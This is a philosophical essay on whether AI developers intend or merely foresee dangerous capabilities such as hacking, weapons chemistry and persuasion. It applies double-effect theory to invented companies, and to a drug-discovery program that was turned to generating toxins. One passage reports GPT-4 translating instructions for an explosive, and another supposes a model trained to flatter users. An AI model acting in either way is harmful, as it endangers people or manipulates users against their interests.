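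Someone can think hard about an effect without intending it. In Bratman's version of the two bombers story, reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the pilot who attacks a munitions plant has "worried a lot" about the children in the school next door but does not intend their deaths. A developer may likewise spend months discussing and measuring its model's hacking skill without intending the model to have it. The company's intention shows in how it responds to the measurements. A product team tries to raise a low score, whereas a safety team is relieved by it.

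Bratman's account is weak when an agent pursues two aims at once. He allows that a person can sensibly attempt two things while knowing that they cannot both succeed. Since it would be irrational to intend both, he concludes that the person merely "endeavours" to do each. Hugh McCann objected that this introduces extra mental states that look very much like intention. The objection is persuasive when a developer trains two trial versions of a model, one of them built to hack, knowing that it will release only one. It would be strange to excuse the hacking version by saying that the company was only endeavouring to produce it.

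### Whether the plan would have failed

A simpler test is whether the plan would still succeed if the effect did not occur. Duff's chapter *Intention in Action* calls this the "test of failure" and gives the example of a teacher who fails a bad essay that deserves to fail. The student, Pat, has annoyed him all term, and he will be pleased if the grade hurts her. If Pat shrugs it off, he has still graded the essay fairly, so any hurt would have been a welcome side effect and not something he intended. Similarly, if a company is pleased with a by-product, that does not show the company aimed at it.

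If Cedar's model could not write exploits, Cedar's security training would have failed. Alder would have been delighted by the same result. Birch's training run would still have succeeded in producing a coding product, but Birch would have lost its later contracts with security firms.

Duff argues that we must apply the test to what a person believed when he acted. Suppose a man writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends him money anyway. On Duff's view, the man intended to deceive her as a means to the money, because he thought he would get it only if the deception worked. The test may seem to give the opposite answer if we look only at the outcome, since he got what he wanted without deceiving her.

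The same reply applies to a developer, Cedar, that uses exploit tasks to improve a model's ordinary coding. If Cedar believes that a model must learn to attack software before it can write secure software, Cedar intends the attacking skill as a means, even if the code later improves for some other reason. But if Cedar includes exploit tasks only because they are difficult and can be marked automatically, the attacking skill is a side effect, since Cedar would be content if the model got better at coding without it. The training data could be identical in both cases.

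On a more generous version of the test, an effect is not part of the intention if it is logically possible for the action to succeed completely without it. *The possibility test for intentions* (Pruss, 2020) attributes the use of this version to Germain Grisez, among others. It raises a form of the closeness problem, because a developer could pass it very easily. A model that programs superbly but cannot write an exploit is logically possible, even if nobody knows how to build one.

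### A formal definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a version of the idea that one can calculate. They assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible result weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. Write U(a) for the expected utility of an action a. The agent intends to affect some outcomes O by doing a if there is a set of outcomes O′, containing O, such that:

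- (a) U(a) ≤ U(a′ with O′ fixed as a would have made it), for the best alternative a′ in a chosen "reference set";
- (b) no smaller part of O′ satisfies (a).

In other words, suppose the agent could have the outcomes in O′ without doing a. If some alternative would then be at least as good as a, those outcomes were the agent's reason for doing a. Condition (b) excludes side effects. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and ends up on the charity's mailing list as a side effect.

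Suppose that a training run would earn a company 10 from coding customers and 3 from security customers who want the model's hacking skill, while not training would earn nothing. If the run costs 8, the company would go ahead even without the security customers, since 10 − 8 = 2. If it costs 12, it would not, since 10 − 12 = −2. Intuitively, the hacking skill is part of the reason for the run only at the higher cost. The definition gives the same result. If the company were going to receive the 3 whether or not it trained the model, not training would be worth 3. At a cost of 8, training makes a profit of 5, so the company would still train the model. At a cost of 12, the profit is only 1, so it would not.

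| Cost of the run | Profit from the run | Staying out but receiving the 3 | Staying out but receiving the 10 | Staying out but receiving both | Income the company intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Coding and security |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Coding only |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Coding and security |

The first row shows why the definition mentions a larger set, O′. At a cost of 2, either income alone would justify the run. The company would have gone ahead without the security income, and also without the coding income, so testing each one separately would suggest that it trained the model for no reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise this problem with a man called Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead and would have planted it for either death alone. They solve it by testing the outcomes together. If the company could get only the 3 or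 only the 10 without training, it would still do better to train and make a profit of 11. If it could get both without training, it would have 13 and no reason to train, so it intends both.

This avoids the absurd result but counts too many effects as intended. The same 3 from security customers is intended when the run costs 2, not intended at 8 and intended again at 12. The change between 8 and 12 makes sense, because at 12 the company depends on that money. At a cost of 2, however, the definition cannot distinguish a reason the company acted on from one it merely had. Suppose the teacher's dislike of Pat alone would have been enough to make him fail her. By this definition he intended to hurt her, even if he thought only about the essay. To find out whether a cheap training run was partly for the security customers, we have to return to Bratman's marks and look at how the company planned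 it.

Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He takes the one that would impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her when his choice is compared with having no job, but only to impress her when it is compared with taking the other job.

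The comparison matters just as much for the run that costs 8. Suppose the company could have made the same model without the hacking skill, at the same cost. That run would earn 10 and make a profit of 2. If the company were going to receive the 3 in security income anyway, the safer run would be worth 5, the same as the real one. By this comparison, the company does intend the security income, provided it foresaw it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set may include whatever society regards as the moral choice. If society expects developers to consider leaving a dangerous skill out, the fact that the run would have gone ahead without the security customers is no defence.

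If there were no security customers and leaving the skill out cost an extra 1, the company would make 2 from the real run and 1 from the safer run. It would then intend to avoid the extra cost, and the skill would be a side effect. Premise 1 would hold, and any complaint would have to be about due care.

Peet reaches a related conclusion without a formula. He thinks people intend one thing *rather than* another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. Similarly, a developer that knowingly releases a model with a dangerous capability might intend to release it rather than release nothing, without intending it to have that capability rather than lack it. If Peet is right, premise 1 is incomplete until the developer names the alternative.

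The formula so far covers only what an agent intends to *affect*, and a company that trains against a skill, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, also intends to affect that skill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step, under which an agent intends only the result it values most among those it thinks possible. A company that tries to suppress hacking and fails thus did not intend to produce it. Ward and colleagues found a fault in this step. A program that recommends videos might score highest when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot cause. Under the second step, the program intends the viewing that happens when the viewer falls asleep, but not the viewing it causes by showing addictive videos. Ward and colleagues' own definition allows an agent to intend only results that it believes its choice can influence.

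They also propose testing intention from the outside by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes course. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. A similar test arises for a company when general training starts to produce hacking skill without special tasks. A company that had added security tasks only to get that skill should now drop them to save money, while one that had added them to improve coding should keep them.

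The test can mislead, as Ward and colleagues show with a conversation in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the danger of the request more obvious, though a naive reading of the change would be that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Similarly, a company that drops its security tasks after a scandal may be reacting to the scandal.

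### By-products that a company adopts

A later intention does not apply to an earlier act. If Birch trained its model for coding customers and discovered the hacking skill afterwards, later sales do not change why it trained the model. But keeping the skill, marketing it or planning a successor around it is a new act, for which Birch needs a new reason.

Suppose Birch can remove the skill only by making the model a worse programmer. To protect its coding business, it keeps the skill and releases the model despite the danger. If Birch could instead remove the skill at no expense and without making the model worse, but still refused, the coding business could not be the reason, and it would be fair to suspect that Birch wants the skill.

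Praise in a launch announcement is weak evidence of intention, for the same reason that the teacher's pleasure is, but it may still count against the company. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) includes a condition, missing from most statements of the doctrine, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where the action has bad effects. A company that celebrates its model's hacking skill would have trouble showing that it meets this condition.

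A contract to provide a capability is stronger evidence that a developer intended it than praise for the capability is. If Birch sells exploit-writing to a security firm, it can't deliver what it sold unless the model can write exploits, so Birch intends its customer to have that capability. Anthropic likewise intended its partners in Project Glasswing to have the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, since it gave them the model for that purpose, whatever it had intended during training.

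Adoption matters most for the next model. Suppose Birch's first training run cost 8 and would have gone ahead for the coding income alone. The successor will cost 12, which coding income cannot cover, so Birch adds the 3 from security customers to its budget. The hacking skill is now part of the reason for the run, even if Birch adds no security tasks and relies on general improvement to produce the skill.

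A company can intend a model to have a skill without training it specifically for that skill. Duff observes that a good darts player can intend to hit the triple twenty because she has enough control over where the dart lands, while a poor player can only hope to hit it. Developers were like the poor player when they could not predict which skills a larger model would have. As general training produces hacking skill more dependably, they can plan on getting it. A developer therefore cannot establish premise 1 just by showing that it used no targeted training.

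OpenAI first welcomed GPT-5.2-Codex's security skill as a by-product, then openly trained GPT-5.3-Codex for it. Anthropic's restraint with Opus 5 after Glasswing shows that a company does not have to take that second step.

We may learn little about a company's character from the fact that a dangerous capability was a by-product. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that the story of the two bombers leaves out too much about the pilots' minds. For all we know, the pilot who attacks the factory would have attacked the school if she had believed that killing the children would help win the war. Birch, too, might have trained its model to write exploits if the model had not gained the skill from other training. That would not mean that Birch intended the skill during training, because intention depends on the reasons an agent actually acts on. But Birch may deserve no credit for lacking that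 intention, since this may have been a matter of luck.

### Whose intention counts

The engineers who choose the training tasks, the managers who approve the budget and the executives who announce the model may want different things from it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can still be an agent in its own right, with intentions that we cannot find simply by counting its members' opinions.

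This can happen in a vote. Suppose Cedar's rule is to train on exploit tasks only if defenders need the skill and its safeguards will hold. One of its three managers believes both claims. Another believes that defenders need the skill but doubts the safeguards. The third trusts the safeguards but sees no need for the skill. Each claim wins by two votes to one, so if Cedar votes on the claims separately and then applies its rule, it will go ahead even though only one manager favours the training. Cedar still intends the skill, because its staff will now look for exploit tasks, protect them from filters and respond when scores fall, which together meet all of Bratman's marks.

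When managers delegate, a company can intend a skill that they did not. Suppose Birch's managers approve a collection of coding tasks and leave the details to an engineer whose bonus depends partly on a security benchmark. To earn the bonus, she fills the collection with exploits. The managers never intended the model to learn this skill, but the company did, because she used authority they had given her in response to an incentive they had created. If she had instead added the exploits out of curiosity and against instructions, the intention would be hers alone, and the company's fault, if any, would be poor supervision.

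When work is divided among many people, each can easily disclaim the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem with blame in an example about fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. Each fisherman can say that the stock would have collapsed whatever he did, and by the formula they use, he may deserve very little blame. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, that agent deserves nearly all the blame, since together they could have fished less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

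Premise 1 concerns the company's intention, because the company is the one raising the foresight defence. An executive's sincere statement that nobody at the top wanted a dangerous capability is relevant but far from decisive. Better evidence would be the reasons staff recorded when they chose the training tasks, the targets the company paid them to meet, and what they changed when the model's hacking scores fell.

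## Whether a general skill can be intended without its dangerous part

A developer whose model could help with chemical weapons may say that it wanted the model to know chemistry, not weapons chemistry. The usual tests for intention do not settle whether this is true, because each test starts from a description of the effect, and the developer has picked a convenient one. The developer can truthfully say that it trained the model on chemistry to help with drug design and homework. It planned for those uses, and its plan would have succeeded even if the model had somehow learned all of chemistry except how to make weapons.

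Almost anyone who causes harm can describe their aim this narrowly. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looked like an intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely tied to a foreseen bad one. Stuchlik (2021) points out in *The Closeness Problem* that if this redescription always works, people hardly ever intend harm. The doctrine of double effect would then fail to rule out much conduct that seems plainly wrong. Defenders of the doctrine therefore have to say when two effects are so closely linked that anyone who intends one must count as intending the other. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

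### The explosion and the death

The standard example comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). A fat man is leading a party of explorers out of a cave when he gets stuck in its mouth, with the others trapped behind him and floodwater rising. Suppose they blast him out with a stick of dynamite and then say they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". His death did nothing to clear the exit, so it seems to be a side effect. Foot thought this defence ridiculous and expected the doctrine's supporters to agree, but she saw that they would have trouble saying where to draw the line between intended and merely foreseen effects.

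Bennett's 1980 lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, made the problem worse. He first looked for a question that would separate the terror bomber from the tactical bomber, such as whether each would still have flown if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs each pilot may revise. If each pilot keeps all his other beliefs, both fly, since the terror bomber still expects morale to collapse. If each revises everything that his beliefs about cause and effect require, neither flies, since the tactical bomber will infer that the factory must have survived too. The question separates them only if each revises only his beliefs about what the deaths would lead to, in which case the terror bomber stays at home and the tactical bomber flies.

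But a terror bomber who answers this question carefully can also deny that he intends the deaths. He needs the civilians to seem dead only for long enough to shorten the war, and he would still have flown if he had believed that they would all revive afterwards. So he intends a long spell of lifelessness and merely foresees that it will be permanent. Bennett called this absurd, yet the same reasoning works for a politician who breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December, knowing that the union will never recover. The politician does seem to intend only that the union be out of action for that month. Bennett could find no principle for accepting the answer about the union while rejecting the one about the bomber, so he concluded that moral judgments should not rest on the idea of something "intended as a means".

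FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, replies that the bomber must also intend some way of making the civilians look dead. He has only ordinary bombs and no way to stun a city, so he intends to make them look dead by killing them, which makes their deaths a means. FitzPatrick admits that the bomber can still make the same excuse as the explorers, by saying that he meant to hit people hard enough to make them look dead and that the blow also killed them.

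It is still worth asking how a developer achieves its aim. A company that wants its model to warn people about poisonous compounds has to teach the model which compounds are poisonous, so it cannot call that knowledge a side effect. But a company that wants a model to be good at chemistry in general does not use weapons knowledge as a means to that aim. To judge its claim that this knowledge is a side effect, we need an account of closeness, which would explain how tightly an effect must be tied to what the company intends before it counts as intended too.

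### What makes two effects too close

Perhaps two effects are too close for someone to intend only one of them when one logically entails the other. By this test, the explorers don't intend the man's death, because he could in principle survive the explosion by a miracle. The test also counts some unintended effects as intended. Markoc observes in a 2016 doctoral thesis that someone can save five people, and know that five is a prime number, without intending to save a prime number of people. Developers would pass this test as easily as they pass the logical-possibility version of the test of failure.

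Near-certainty that an outcome will occur is also a poor test of whether someone intends it. Someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five people may be sure that it will kill a man trapped on the side track, but she does not intend his death, just as the tactical bomber does not intend the deaths near the factory. The test would also give developers a reason to avoid studying their models, because a company that studied its next model and confidently predicted a dangerous skill would count as intending it, while a company that never looked would not.

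FitzPatrick's own answer uses the difference between causing something and constituting it. Turning the trolley causes the death of the man on the side track, which is a separate, later event, whereas the fat man's death consists in his being blown to bits. FitzPatrick holds that someone who knows that one state of affairs constitutes another cannot intend the first without intending the second. Under this rule, an agent who deliberately injures someone can still foresee a further harm without intending it. A woman who cuts an attacker on Monday to get away from him may foresee that he will die on Tuesday without intending his death, since the cut and the death are plainly two events. FitzPatrick accepts that some cases in between have no clear answer.

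FitzPatrick applies the rule to a bomber who flattens a whole district to kill one militant. The bomber cannot claim he was trying to miss the other residents, because his weapon is indiscriminate. Destroying the district constitutes destroying the people in it, much as erasing a computer file erases the text. Even so, FitzPatrick thinks this bombing is typically less bad than terror bombing, since the bomber is not using the residents for anything and would be glad if they were elsewhere.

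FitzPatrick added an exception to his account because of a case about grades. Suppose a university rules that any student with an F is ineligible for financial aid. Having an F then constitutes being ineligible, yet a teacher who knows and dislikes the rule can surely give a deserved F without intending the student to lose her aid. According to FitzPatrick, this is because other people made the rule and the teacher can disown it, so he limits his account to natural links. The exception doesn't help a developer who says that its model's skill in chemistry is dangerous only because other people might misuse it. It covers rules that make one thing count as another, and how much a model could help a poisoner depends on chemistry rather than on such a rule.

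Markoc has two objections to this account. First, he takes natural constitution to be the working of physical laws under normal conditions, so turning the trolley would also constitute the trapped man's death. FitzPatrick can answer that the turning and the death happen at different times and places. Second, Markoc uses the prime number example again. Saving five people seems to constitute saving a prime number of people, with no human rule involved, yet nobody intends to save a prime number. This is a real counterexample, but perhaps not a damaging one. Nobody has complained about a rescue because the number saved was prime, so we have had no reason to settle whether the rescuer intended that.

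Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the question of closeness by asking whether the agent intends to involve people in something that will harm them, regardless of what he says about the harm itself. The terror bomber intends the civilians to be under his bombs, and the explorers intend the man to be in the explosion. Both cases therefore count as what Quinn calls "direct agency", which needs more justification than indirect agency, in which the victims' involvement does not serve the agent's purpose. Pruss (2020) restates the idea for cases of killing as the principle that it is wrong to intend an effect on an innocent person if the effect is a harm and the agent foresees that it will result in death.

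FitzPatrick's counterexample is a bomber who plans to destroy an evacuated city so that the enemy government, watching from a distance, will believe thousands have died. At the last minute he learns the residents have come back, and he bombs the city anyway. Their presence contributes nothing to his plan, so by Quinn's test this is indirect agency, like the tactical bomber's, but it seems much closer to terror bombing.

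Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, offer another, about a bomb in a library beside some valuable books. In one version, we send an unsuspecting woman, Mary, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, we carry it to the table where she is working and run. Few people would accept that the first is harder to justify, but Quinn has to say it is, because there we use Mary to move the bomb, whereas in the second she merely happens to be sitting where we put it.

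None of these answers is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear resolution, and Lee (2025), in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, argues that the strongest version of the objection is an unsolved dilemma. FitzPatrick's account is the most useful for judging developers because it depends on how the general skill and the dangerous one are related, which people can investigate.

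Closeness might show that a developer intended the dangerous capability, which would defeat premise 1 of the foresight defence. But it could not show that the developer intended anyone's death, because a model's dangerous skill never constitutes the harm itself. Another person must decide to use that skill before a poisoning can result from it.

### Weapons chemistry inside general chemistry

Much of the chemistry relevant to weapons is general chemistry. How reactions proceed, how to purify a product and how to work back from a target molecule to a series of steps are the same whether the product is a medicine or a poison. A model that can plan the synthesis of almost any molecule can therefore plan the synthesis of some harmful ones. Here the dangerous skill is part of the general one, and a developer that knows this is in much the same position as the man who bombs a district. It had no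 use for the harmful part and would have preferred a model without it. But if it trained the model on all the chemistry it could collect and rewarded every correct answer, it cannot claim that it was aiming only at the harmless part.

Other dangerous knowledge is better described as a consequence. A capable model may work out a step that appeared nowhere in its training material by combining principles that did. The developer supplied the principles, but the model combines them months later, when a user asks. This resembles the cut on Monday and the death on Tuesday. The developer can say that it intended the model to know the principles and only foresaw what users might get it to infer from them. But the model already had the ability to make the inference when training ended, so this is one of FitzPatrick's unclear cases.

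There is also knowledge specific to weapons, such as how people have made, stored and spread particular agents. Students and drug designers need almost none of it. A developer could try to keep it out of the training data, and would have to test how well that works. The claim to have wanted only chemistry is most believable for this material, because general chemistry neither contains it nor depends on it. A developer that says "we wanted chemistry, not weapons chemistry" therefore needs to specify which part of weapons chemistry it means.

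*What have I done?* proposes relying on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, instead of a theory of closeness. This works quite well for human teachers. People would say that a course on nerve agents trains students to make weapons, but not that a university's organic chemistry department does, even though some of its lessons would help. But most people have no settled idea of what counts as teaching a model to do something, so for now this approach gives developers little guidance.

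### Security work and persuasion

Claude Opus 5 lags at exploiting security flaws, which shows that the useful skill of finding flaws is partly separate from the dangerous skill of exploiting them. A developer that wanted a model only to find flaws could therefore plausibly say that it did not intend the model to exploit them.

A developer has less room than this suggests to teach a model to find flaws without teaching it to exploit them. Showing that someone could use a flaw is the most convincing proof that it is serious, so a developer may well reward a model for making the faulty program crash. That developer intends the crash, which is often the first step of an exploit, as a means of teaching the model to find flaws, whatever it thinks of the later steps. The separation may also be temporary. Opus 5.5 had caught up at exploitation about two months after Opus 5 appeared. If models soon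 gain whatever a developer leaves out through general improvement, the two skills are separable only in models below a certain level of ability.

Persuasion is harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A doctor persuading a nervous patient to accept a useful treatment has to notice what worries the patient, choose the considerations that matter to him and explain them clearly. A fraud selling a useless treatment needs the same abilities. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) contrasts the view that danger lies in a thing's own properties with the view that it lies in the user's intention. Persuasion mostly fits the second view, whereas a recipe for a poison fits the first. A developer that trained a model to be persuasive could not plausibly say that it intended only the honest part of the skill.

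The overlap is only partial, however. As Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made their models more persuasive, the models' claims tended to become less accurate. Some of the added persuasiveness may therefore have come from stretching the facts, which a model could avoid and still persuade people. A developer could check the claims during training and reward convincing answers only when they were true. That would probably remove some of the danger, though a model can also mislead people by selecting accurate facts that favor one side.

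Quinn's question can have a different answer for persuasion than for chemical attacks or hacking. The eventual victims of a chemical attack have no role in the plans of the company that made the model. Neither do a hacker's victims, so even Cedar, the imaginary company that deliberately trains its model to write exploits, would not be involving them in anything. But a persuasive model acts on the people who talk to it. Suppose a company trains a model to flatter its users so that they will keep talking, and foresees that this will harm some of them. The company is involving those people in something for its own purposes, and it profits precisely because they are involved. As Fischer and colleagues explain, Quinn counts this as direct agency only if the agent also violates the person's rights, but deception and manipulation would meet that condition. The company could not excuse itself by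 saying that it wanted long conversations and not the harm.

### How separability affects the excuse

Suppose a developer knows that its training data includes a folder of old weapons manuals, which an employee could delete in an afternoon, but leaves it in. The developer has a strong argument that the manuals were not part of the chemistry it wanted the model to learn, since the model would have been just as good at chemistry without them. But this also makes it very hard to explain why the developer kept them. Either nobody bothered to delete them, which was a failure to take due care, or somebody wanted them kept, in which case the developer's claim that it did not intend the weapons skill was false.

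If a model can plan the synthesis of a poison only because it can plan syntheses generally, its developer has a weak claim to have intended the general skill without the dangerous part, because the two are hardly distinct. But nobody can reasonably ask why the developer left the dangerous part in, because removing it would have meant giving up the skill for which the developer built the model.

When the dangerous part of a skill is easier to separate from the rest, a developer can more plausibly claim not to have intended it, but has less excuse for leaving it in. The foresight defence requires both that the developer did not intend the capability (premise 1) and that the developer took due care (part of premise 4), so facts that support one requirement tend to undermine the other. A developer can meet both by removing the separable part, or by making a serious but unsuccessful attempt to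 remove it.

Most real cases lie between the folder and the synthesis planner, because removing the danger also removes some of the benefit. A filter that catches weapons manuals may also catch papers on antidotes. The strength of the developer's excuse then depends on how much benefit it would have lost and how much danger it would have removed. Even if the general skill can be separated from its dangerous part, that shows only that the developer could have intended the skill alone, and whether it did depends on its reasons.

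### A program that had to know what was poisonous

In drug design, the general skill can't be separated from its dangerous part. A promising compound is useless if it damages the heart or the liver, and laboratory tests for this are slow and expensive. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) describes how models trained on public databases now predict such damage before a compound reaches patients. A program that designs new molecules can penalize those predicted to be harmful, so that it searches for compounds that are both effective and safe.

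*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of research on cancer drugs, describes a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-discovery program's scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. After this small change, the program generated tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. The group made none of them, so nobody knows whether the new ones would be as poisonous as predicted.

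The designers of such a program cannot say that its ability to predict toxicity was a side effect, because they intended to use those predictions to avoid poisonous drugs. They also intended the program to be able to search through possible molecules. Searching for poisons requires only these two abilities and a change that makes the program favor poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. Somebody has to make that change, but it is so small that the designers can hardly claim they intended the safe ability without the dangerous one.

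That is less harsh than it sounds on people who were trying to make medicines safer, because they have an excellent excuse. Without a way to predict toxicity, the program would propose harmful drugs. The company with the folder of manuals has a much better claim under premise 1 but hardly any excuse, and it is surely more to blame. Premise 1 by itself is therefore a poor guide to blame.

The drug designers still have to justify building the program and take care over who can use or alter it. They cannot meet that duty by removing the dangerous knowledge. *HybridMolGen* (2026), which presents a newer molecule-generating program, acknowledges that the same method could produce toxic compounds and describes a mandatory filter to screen them out. The filter predicts toxicity, so it contains the knowledge that someone looking for poisons would want. Urbina's group took a different precaution by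 withholding the operational details when it published its warning.

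## Whether intention changes what it is permissible to do

The chemists who build a toxicity predictor intend it to recognise poisons, yet they seem to do nothing wrong, so intending a dangerous capability does not by itself make an act impermissible. Premise 2 of the foresight defence concerns the harm that a capability leads to, and holds that merely foreseen harm counts less against an agent than intended harm. This could mean that causing the harm is sometimes permissible only if the agent does not intend it, as the doctrine of double effect holds, or that an agent who merely foresees the harm deserves less blame. Thomson (1991) explains in *Self-Defense* that a man who merely has an excuse for killing someone ought not to have done it, though the excuse makes him less at fault, while a man who was permitted to kill did nothing wrong and needs no excuse.

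Suppose two more imaginary companies, Dogwood and Elm, release identical models that can write exploits, with identical safeguards. Dogwood regrets that its model has this ability, while Elm is delighted. If intention affects permissibility, it may have been permissible for Dogwood to release its model but not for Elm, even though users could not tell the two models apart.

Most moral philosophers once accepted that intention can affect whether an act is permissible. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, dates the end of that consensus to about 1970 and thinks supporters of the doctrine of double effect are now probably a minority. As an editor of *Ethics* from 2000 to 2007, he read submissions by younger philosophers that dismissed the doctrine in a footnote. Philippa Foot denied in 1967 that the distinction between intended and foreseen effects mattered to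 moral judgement, but Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, points out that by 1985 she thought she had been wrong.

### Why an agent's aim might matter

Elizabeth Anscombe (1961) argued in *War and Murder* that without the distinction between intended and foreseen harm there could be no absolute prohibitions. She was defending the Christian teaching that nobody may commit murder, whatever good might come of it. Suppose a gang will kill a hostage unless a chemist makes it a nerve agent. If people are as answerable for the results they foresee as for what they do, the chemist murders the hostage if she refuses and whoever the gang poisons if she agrees. A ban on murder then cannot guide her, and she can only work out which choice does less harm. On Anscombe's view, the chemist who refuses is no murderer, because the hostage's death was neither her aim nor her means,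 and her only alternative was absolutely forbidden.

This argument is of little help to developers, who are rarely in the chemist's position. A company that foresees attacks with its model can usually delay the release or restrict access without doing anything forbidden. Anscombe also accepted the distinction in some less desperate cases, such as when a doctor gives a dying patient a painkiller that may be fatal. But she said that outside the absolute prohibitions, what is just often depends partly on a prudent weighing of consequences. Most decisions about releasing a model fall outside those prohibitions.

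She also harshly criticized people who abused the doctrine. She complained that since the seventeenth century theologians had treated an intention as an inner act that anyone can produce at will, so that people could make almost any action lawful by giving themselves a little speech about what they meant to be doing. One such teaching allowed a servant to hold the ladder for his criminal master, provided he did it only to keep his job. A company that announces after training that it never meant its model to hack is abusing the doctrine in the same way, unless its conduct during training supports the claim.

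Thomas Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, argued for the distinction without relying on absolute prohibitions. He held that someone who aims at an evil, even as a means, lets that evil guide what he does. If the families under the terror bomber's flight path move to a shelter, he has to change course and follow them, so his plan requires him to pursue an evil that ought to repel him. The tactical bomber has no reason to follow them. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* describes a similar contrast, in which an agent *seeks* the effects he intends but only *causes* the side effects.

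Nagel's argument captures what is repellent about the terror bomber's planning. However, it describes only the planning, and the doctrine's critics deny that a fault in the planning makes the bombing impermissible.

Warren Quinn argued that the terror bomber presumes the civilians are available for his purposes, and that this is offensive beyond the harm itself. According to McMahan, Quinn held that people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm. This is why Quinn required more justification for direct agency.

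Thomson doubts that using people is especially disrespectful. She imagines a workman on an underground railway line with a train coming towards him. In one version, he pulls another workman out of an alcove and takes his place. In another, he forces his way into the alcove and crushes the man inside. In the third, there is no alcove, and he shoves a colleague in front of the train to stop it. He uses someone only in the third version, yet Thomson finds all three equally bad. The man crushed in the alcove dies because the workman behaved as if he were not there, which is also disrespectful. If a developer carelessly releases a model and thieves use it to steal people's records, those people could similarly complain that the developer behaved as if they were not there.

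Reibetanz (1998) raises a different difficulty. A person can do something that seems permissible, even something the doctrine is supposed to permit, for the reasons Quinn objects to. If acting for those reasons is always wrong, the doctrine forbids acts that its supporters want to allow.

### The consequentialist reply

Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" for the view she attributed to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who denied that the distinction between intended and foreseen effects matters. Consequentialists accept the result that alarmed her, which is that the chemist should compare the hostage's death with the deaths the nerve agent would cause, regardless of which the chemist would intend. According to McMahan, most consequentialists think a person may intend a bad effect whenever it is a necessary means to the greatest good.

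On this view, harm that a developer merely foresaw counts in full, as it does in the first version of Thomas Douglas's calculation.

One objection to the view is that it permits some terrorism. If killing civilians would end a war soonest and with the fewest deaths, the view implies that the terror bomber should go ahead. Some consequentialists accept this and reply that our moral intuitions have no special authority. Their reply is consistent, but it will not persuade people who are more certain that terrorism is wrong than they are of any moral theory.

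A consequentialist can still give intention a small role. McMahan notes that many people think the world is slightly worse when someone acts with a bad intention than when someone does the same thing with a good one. That small difference could decide a very close case, but it would hardly matter when the harm at stake is a large theft or a poisoning.

### Looking inward

Judith Jarvis Thomson was not a consequentialist, and her objection worries people who agree with the doctrine that terror bombing is wrong. A pilot has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may. Thomson says the doctrine would require us to answer that he may drop the bombs if he would intend to destroy the factory, but not if he would intend to kill the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" she comments. The pilot needs to know about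 the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own intentions.

Thomson adds the case of Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Surely he may give it to her, since she needs it to live. Alfred is gravely at fault, but Thomson concludes that intention bears only on fault, not on whether an act is permissible.

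McMahan replies that the doctrine does not require people to examine their own intentions. A pilot who wants to act rightly usually has no settled intention until he has decided whether he may bomb. But a pilot who already plans to terrorise the enemy can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*. Thomson would agree that terrorising the enemy does not justify killing children, and it is not strange to tell the pilot so.

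This is a good answer about the pilot. Alfred's case is harder, because he wrongly believes he has bought poison and so has no decent reason to give it to his wife. McMahan says that "permissible" has several senses. It is permissible for Alfred to give her the medicine given the facts, but not given what he believes. If we knew the truth and had no right to take the medicine from him, we should encourage him to give it to her, even though he would think he was murdering her.

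In a later article, which Cavanaugh quotes, Thomson describes a patient in agony whose only available doctor wants to kill him out of revenge. An injection that would relieve his pain would also kill him, and he is desperate to have it. If the doctor's intention makes the injection impermissible, the patient must go on suffering. Cavanaugh thinks this doctor has put herself in a moral dilemma, because relieving pain is part of her job and she has stopped aiming at it with this patient. He is more lenient towards a doctor who knows she wants to relieve the pain but can't be sure she doesn't also want the patient dead. He thinks she may give the injection if nobody else is available.

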